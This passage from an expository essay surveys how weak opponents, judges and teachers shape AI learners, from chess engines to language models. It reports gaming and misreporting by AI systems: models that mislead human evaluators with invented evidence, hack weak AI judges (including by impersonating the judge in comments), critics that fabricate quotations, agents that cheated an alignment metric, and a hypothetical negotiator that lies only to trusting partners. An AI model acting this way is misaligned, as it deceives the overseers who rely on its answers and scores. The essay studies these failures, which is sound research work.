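There is much less evidence about the effect of an opponent's style. The closest work is in simulated football. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained some teams only against the newest version of a main team, to exploit its weaknesses. They thought these teams might discover a new style of play while learning to counter it. That would be adaptation rather than copying, but they suggested it only as a possibility and did not report it as a finding. They did find that teams tended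 to play alike when each new team continued training from the previous one, even though the opponents changed, so a learner's starting point can matter more than its opponent. To get a wider range of styles, they varied the rewards.

No published chess experiment seems to have trained identical learners against opponents that differ only in style. The predictions for the sound and unsound attackers rest on reasoning alone. Willow's training errors and the Leela odds bots give better support to the prediction for the bad defender, but neither case separates poor defence from other weaknesses. The prediction for the copy with a bonus is also untested, although such a bonus can make the copy itself aggressive, as it did in the fighting games.

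Suitable opponents for a chess experiment already exist. On Pohl's list, Patricia 5.0 and a version of Rebel Extreme have almost the same rating, 3395 and 3402, but Patricia is more aggressive, with an EAS score of about 751,000 compared with about 428,000. An engineer could train one copy of a network against each engine, then test both copies against a separate group of engines and count sacrifices in every game, including losses. Both opponents are attackers by ordinary standards, so a quieter engine of the same strength would be a useful third opponent.

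### Why self-play systems attack

AlphaZero developed its attacking play without an outside attacker, but its opponents in self-play could still have shaped its style. Its only reward was the result of the game, so it could learn to attack if attacking won games. At the start of self-play both sides defend almost at random, so each has a bad defender to attack. As their defence improves, only sound attacks should keep winning.

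This explanation is plausible, but any habit of a self-play system could be explained by saying that it won games. To test the explanation, an engineer could save the network at intervals during training and measure how often each version attacks and how often its attacks are sound. If the explanation is right, early versions should make unsound attacks, and later versions should give those up before the sound ones.

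Strength itself may also produce attacking play, because a player who sees further will find more sacrifices that work. Kulju attributes Stockfish's EAS score, the highest among the top engines he compared, to its tactical ability.

Systems trained to win can develop different styles. Zahavy and colleagues trained players that were fairly close in strength but had different habits. They also cite earlier research in which separate AlphaZero training runs produced players that favored different moves in the same opening. Training rules out styles that lose too often, but several others may remain. Which one a system adopts may depend partly on which plans happened to work early in its training.

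## Language models trained with weak opponents, weak judges and weak teachers

Language models begin as imitators, which makes them a harder test of the argument than chess engines. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and so has no habits taken from other players, whereas a language model learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, mistakes included, before anyone trains it on results. In later training, a weaker party can be an opponent whose moves the model has to answer, a judge who scores the model's answers, or a teacher whose answers the model learns to reproduce.

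### Which words count as targets

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When it plays a game in text, the record contains its own turns and its opponent's, and it reads everything so far before producing the next token. Training on such a record usually reduces

$$-\sum_j m_j\log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is a token, $t_{<j}$ is all the text before it, and $m_j$ is 1 or 0. These ones and zeros form the *loss mask*. For chat models, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) sets $m_j$ to 1 in the assistant's replies and 0 in the user's messages. A masked token still affects the model's predictions as context, but no update makes the model more likely to write it. If $m_j$ were 1 everywhere, the same formula would train the model to imitate both players, and the opponent's blunders would become targets.

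Reinforcement learning uses the same mask but weights the remaining tokens by the result. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes this as the straightforward way to extend training from single replies to long exchanges with users and software tools. For poker, *ECHO-2* (2026) counts the markers that open each turn and keeps only the odd-numbered turns after the opening instructions, because those belong to the agent. If the count were off by one, the agent would train on the other side's turns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that such mistakes are easy to make and spoil training without being noticed. It recommends building the mask as the game record grows and checking it in code.

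Some engineers leave the other party's text partly unmasked. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes giving prompt tokens some weight in the training loss, on the grounds that a model that learns nothing from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones. In a game, this would train the model to predict its opponent. The turn markers could keep those predictions out of the model's own turns, much as the side to move did for the Leela odds networks, but the model would use the same parameters for both kinds of turn.

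A mask also can't stop the model from learning its opponent's bad ideas. If the model uses its opponent's faulty argument in its own turn and still wins, the update reinforces that argument, because the mask doesn't cover the model's own words.

### Weak opponents in language games

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a language model's opponent. The model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, played six games, including Connect Four, Nim and a three-card form of poker. Its opponents were a random player, a copy of itself, and a tree-search program that ran between 5 and 1,000 simulations per move. Before training, the model scored 56.59% against the random player, 35.24% against the search program at its weakest, and 5.40% against the search program at its strongest.

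Their training method, SCO-PAL, rates a move $a$ in position $s$ by how often the model won after playing it:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{N_{\text{win}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

The model first imitates its own moves that score above 0.5. A second stage makes those moves more likely and its other moves less likely. An outside opponent's moves appear only in the prompt, so they are never training targets.

Self-play gave the best average result against four test opponents, ahead of training against weaker or stronger players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to variety. When one side was much better, it kept winning in the same ways, and the games had less varied moves. Self-play also gave the most even mix of good and bad moves to learn from.

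The fixed threshold of 0.5 may explain part of the difference. Against the random player, the model wins more than half its games, so an average move counts as good even if a competent opponent would punish it. Against the strongest search program, it wins about one game in twenty, so most of its sound moves count as bad. Comparing each move with the model's average result against that opponent would correct for this. The researchers tried repeating samples from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play, and the trained model got worse. But repeated samples add no new positions, so this doesn't show what effect more games would have had.

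The model trained by self-play improved against every type of test opponent:

| Test opponent | Score before training | Score after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 52.44% | 70.15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.09% | 64.84% |
| GPT-4 | 28.40% | 54.76% |
| Search with 1,000 simulations | 5.75% | 10.57% |

It still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim to the search program. In three games it had not trained on, its average score against a random player rose from 65% to 73%. Most of that gain came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its score rose from 37% to 60%, while its score in a blind auction fell slightly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (70.54% before and 70.65% after).

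*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Its main 4-billion-parameter model learned tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and a simple negotiation game. In self-play, one network played both sides.

Training collapsed with a random opponent. Against a fixed language model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner won no games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. A learner trained by self-play won between 50% and 53% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the learner was exploiting Gemini instead of continuing to learn. The win rates can't establish this, because a learner that was improving would also beat a fixed opponent more often, while a self-play learner should always score near 50% against its recent self. On broader tests, training against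 fixed opponents produced smaller gains than self-play, and those gains levelled off, which is better evidence for the interpretation.

Self-play on all three games raised the model's average on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised it to 39.7%. Across six games, three of them new, the self-play model won 59.5% of the time against Gemini-2.0-Flash, up from 18.7% before training. However, the ordinary instruction-following version of the model scored 57.6% without this game training. Much of the improvement in games may therefore come from learning to follow instructions and give legal moves rather than from better strategy.

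Self-play also failed when the researchers removed the separate baseline for each game and seat. The model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score dropped from 35% to 12%. A collapse during training against a weak opponent may likewise come more from the update rule than from the opponent.

The opponent's effect on general ability seems modest. In *GIFT* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 75% success at tic-tac-toe after training against Qwen3-14B and 46% after training against Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its scores on general tests changed less. Mathematics fell from 25.8 to 22.4, while several others rose.

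An opponent can influence a learner in this way even when nobody updates the learner's parameters. In *TextCraft* (2026), which uses a text-based strategy game, a teacher model studies the student's games and writes a handbook for the student to read before playing again. The handbooks contained counters to whatever units the training opponent had used, and only some of the counters worked against other opponents. Against a bot that always attacked early, one student won every training game from the second round onward, so its teacher had no more defeats to learn from. The experiment was small, with one run for each combination of student and training opponent, but the result resembles what happens when a chess program consistently beats a fixed training opponent.

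### Weak judges

When a language model is trained with a judge, the judge's verdict replaces the result of the game. Suppose the model can solve a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and the judge accepts all its correct solutions and rejects its honest failures. If the judge also accepts 60% of confident bluffs, bluffing is rewarded 60% of the time and honest work 30%. The model will learn to bluff, although the judge never bluffed and no update trained the model to imitate the judge's words. The calculation is the same as for the trap, with a gullible judge in place of a careless opponent.

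A model that exploits a judge can still make the same errors as one that copies the judge. A judge with a false belief will reward answers that agree with that belief, so the model may repeat the mistake. A chess opponent has less scope to pass on its errors this way, because the rules decide who won.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration with human judges, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a *reward model* usually learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then trains to get high scores from it. The reward model can pick up human errors by imitating the ratings, and the language model can then exploit those errors.

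Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. To reward the answers, they used two reward models based on human judgments. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

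After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' answers, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 on the programs. The answers were barely more correct. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers about the passages that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Both models had adapted to what the evaluators would miss. The model answering questions about passages supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, as it helped the humans playing against the rook-odds bot.

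Recent experiments replace the human with a language model, which lets researchers compare judges of different strengths. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
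|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest of these judges prevented the decline but produced no improvement. One answer it accepted, from a larger learner, was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

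Wang repeated the training with rewards for answers that were actually correct, to check whether the judge was responsible. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then gained 5.4 percentage points, which it had not done with any judge. The half-billion model made no detectable gain even with these rewards, so its lack of improvement under the best judge may reflect its own limits. Its fall to 2% is harder to explain by those limits.

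The same pattern appears in larger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model had started inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With a weaker judge, this kind of exploitation started sooner. A large judge can also be exploited. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that stopped solving problems and wrote only empty opening phrases, which a judge with 72 billion parameters kept rewarding.

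A judge may have many flaws that the learner never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a learner would exploit first by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{exposure}=\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat p$ is how often the untrained learner produces a given kind of bad answer, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the learner produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. The judge accepts another kind 30% of the time, and the learner produces it once in 100 attempts. The second kind's exposure is about 33 times as high, so the learner should exploit it first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

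This rule picked the right flaw in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the false-positive rate alone picked it in only six. The researchers had to plant the bad answers in the learner's earlier training because the original model almost never produced them. The rule therefore predicts which flaw will be exploited first if exploitation begins, but is less informative about how often it begins in ordinary training. The result also shows that visited positions matter here as they do in chess, because a judge's mistake has no effect until the learner does something that triggers it.

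### Weak teachers

A teacher's answers are training targets, so the argument gives no protection against copying them. Yet a student can still do better than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, studied this as a model of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels for one at the level of GPT-4, the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the difference between them. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

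$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when trained on correct labels. The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%.

Averaging can remove errors that vary from one example to the next, as it did in the chess networks trained on weak players' games, but it doesn't explain how a student avoids its teacher's consistent errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work: the student may be able to represent more than the teacher, be penalized more strongly for complicated solutions, or stop training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that too much training makes a student fit the weak labels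 too closely. More training therefore makes the student more like its weak teacher, whereas in the chess examples it brought the learner closer to exploiting its weak opponent.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple linear student. The teacher's squared error has a part the student can represent, $E_{\text{in}}$, and a part it can't, $E_{\text{out}}$. If $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, then

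$$\text{teacher's error}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student's error}=A+E_{\text{in}}$$

The student therefore beats the teacher when $E_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $A$, and one of two equally accurate teachers can produce a much better student. Suppose $A$ is 2 and both teachers have an error of 5. If $E_{\text{out}}$ is 4 for the first teacher, its student has an error of 1 + 2 = 3. If $E_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for the second teacher, its student has an error of 4 + 2 = 6.

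This fits the chess programs that Paulsen and Fürnkranz trained on amateurs' games, which learned to assign the queen a low value but did not learn the amateurs' oversights. The formula itself doesn't apply to large language models, which are not linear and can represent most of the errors a weak teacher makes.

Better methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on a particular task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days testing earlier methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, then reached 0.97 in five more days, working a combined 800 hours. Anthropic writes in a technical account that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results then "vanished in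 production". A high PGR on a research task is therefore weak evidence that a method will keep a teacher's errors out of a system that people use.

Traits can also pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the procedure. A prompt makes the teacher behave as if obsessed with cats, and it then continues sequences of numbers. The student trains only on those numbers but sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model when teacher and student shared a starting model.

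A short calculation suggests why the shared start matters. Suppose both begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to them. For any input, the change alters the outputs by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's takes a step proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The part of that step in the direction of $\Delta$ is proportional to

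$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, either moves the student in the direction the teacher changed or causes no movement along that direction. This result would not follow if the student started from different parameters than the teacher did, because its outputs would then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

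The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be too small to notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, engineers could avoid the effect by using a different training method. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results on GPT models harder to interpret.

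Subliminal learning is another reason to mask an opponent's turns. If the opponent is a copy of the learner prompted to be reckless, its moves may look ordinary one by one, so filtering out obvious blunders wouldn't necessarily remove the trait from the data. Masking the opponent's turns keeps its tokens out of the loss, so the learner can't pick up the trait by training on them.

### Can a designer shape a system through its partners?

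Giving a large language model only weak partners is unlikely to keep it weak, because it has already acquired many abilities from text and weak partners don't remove them. The game experiments offer some support for the approach, since training against random players gave poor results and training against a fixed model levelled off, but those models were still learning their task. Weak-to-strong generalization is direct evidence against the approach, because the student exceeds the weaker model even when that model supplies its labels. Similarly, in the chess network Maia-2, retraining only the final layer recovered most of the strong moves that the network had not been playing at its beginner setting.

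The case for using partners to shape character is stronger, because partners help determine which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose a negotiating model gains 10 points from a lie that its partner believes and loses 30 if the partner catches it. Lying gains points on average if partners catch fewer than one lie in four. With a trusting partner who catches 5% of lies, each lie is worth 8 points on average, and with a sceptical partner who catches 40%, it is worth −6. On these numbers, a designer who wants an honest negotiator should train it with the sceptical partner.

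Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a critic to their mathematics training. One copy of the model solved a problem, another argued that the solution was wrong, and the weak judge chose between them. The two copies shared parameters and kept learning. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak instead of declining. With an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic helped further.

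In preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which swayed the judge. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations and made false accusations, so a partner chosen to keep the model honest may itself learn to deceive if deception wins.

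Telling a partner how to behave may not be enough to prevent this. One version of the critic's prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but its reward came from persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. This critic learned the same hostile, nitpicking style as one prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. The reward could also override a bad instruction, as when a solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead. Both results suggest that a designer should check which behaviour training will reward before relying on a partner's initial character. They are weaker evidence about character built in by earlier training, which may be harder to change than a prompt.

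Even with well-chosen partners, a model may learn to behave well only with partners like them. Suppose the negotiating model meets trusting partners in 40% of its training and sceptical ones in the rest. If it can't tell them apart, a lie earns $0.4\times8-0.6\times6=-0.4$ points on average, so it should learn not to lie. If it can, it should learn to lie only to the trusting ones. Adding more sceptics wouldn't help in that case, because their reactions don't change what a lie to a trusting partner earns.

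Language models have plenty of information for telling partners apart, because their context includes the earlier conversation. In one poker game recorded by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote that its opponent had held a king and won in both previous rounds, and reasoned about how to exploit the opponent's apparent habits. This is one example, and the reasoning was not very good, but this kind of inference would let a model treat partners differently.

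To test whether a model has learned from its training partners when honesty is to its advantage, a designer could train identical models with trusting, sceptical or mixed partners, then have each negotiate with new partners of both kinds. The partner's type should be obvious in some test conversations and concealed in others. A model has learned this if it is honest when it can't identify its partner's type but lies to partners it recognizes as trusting.
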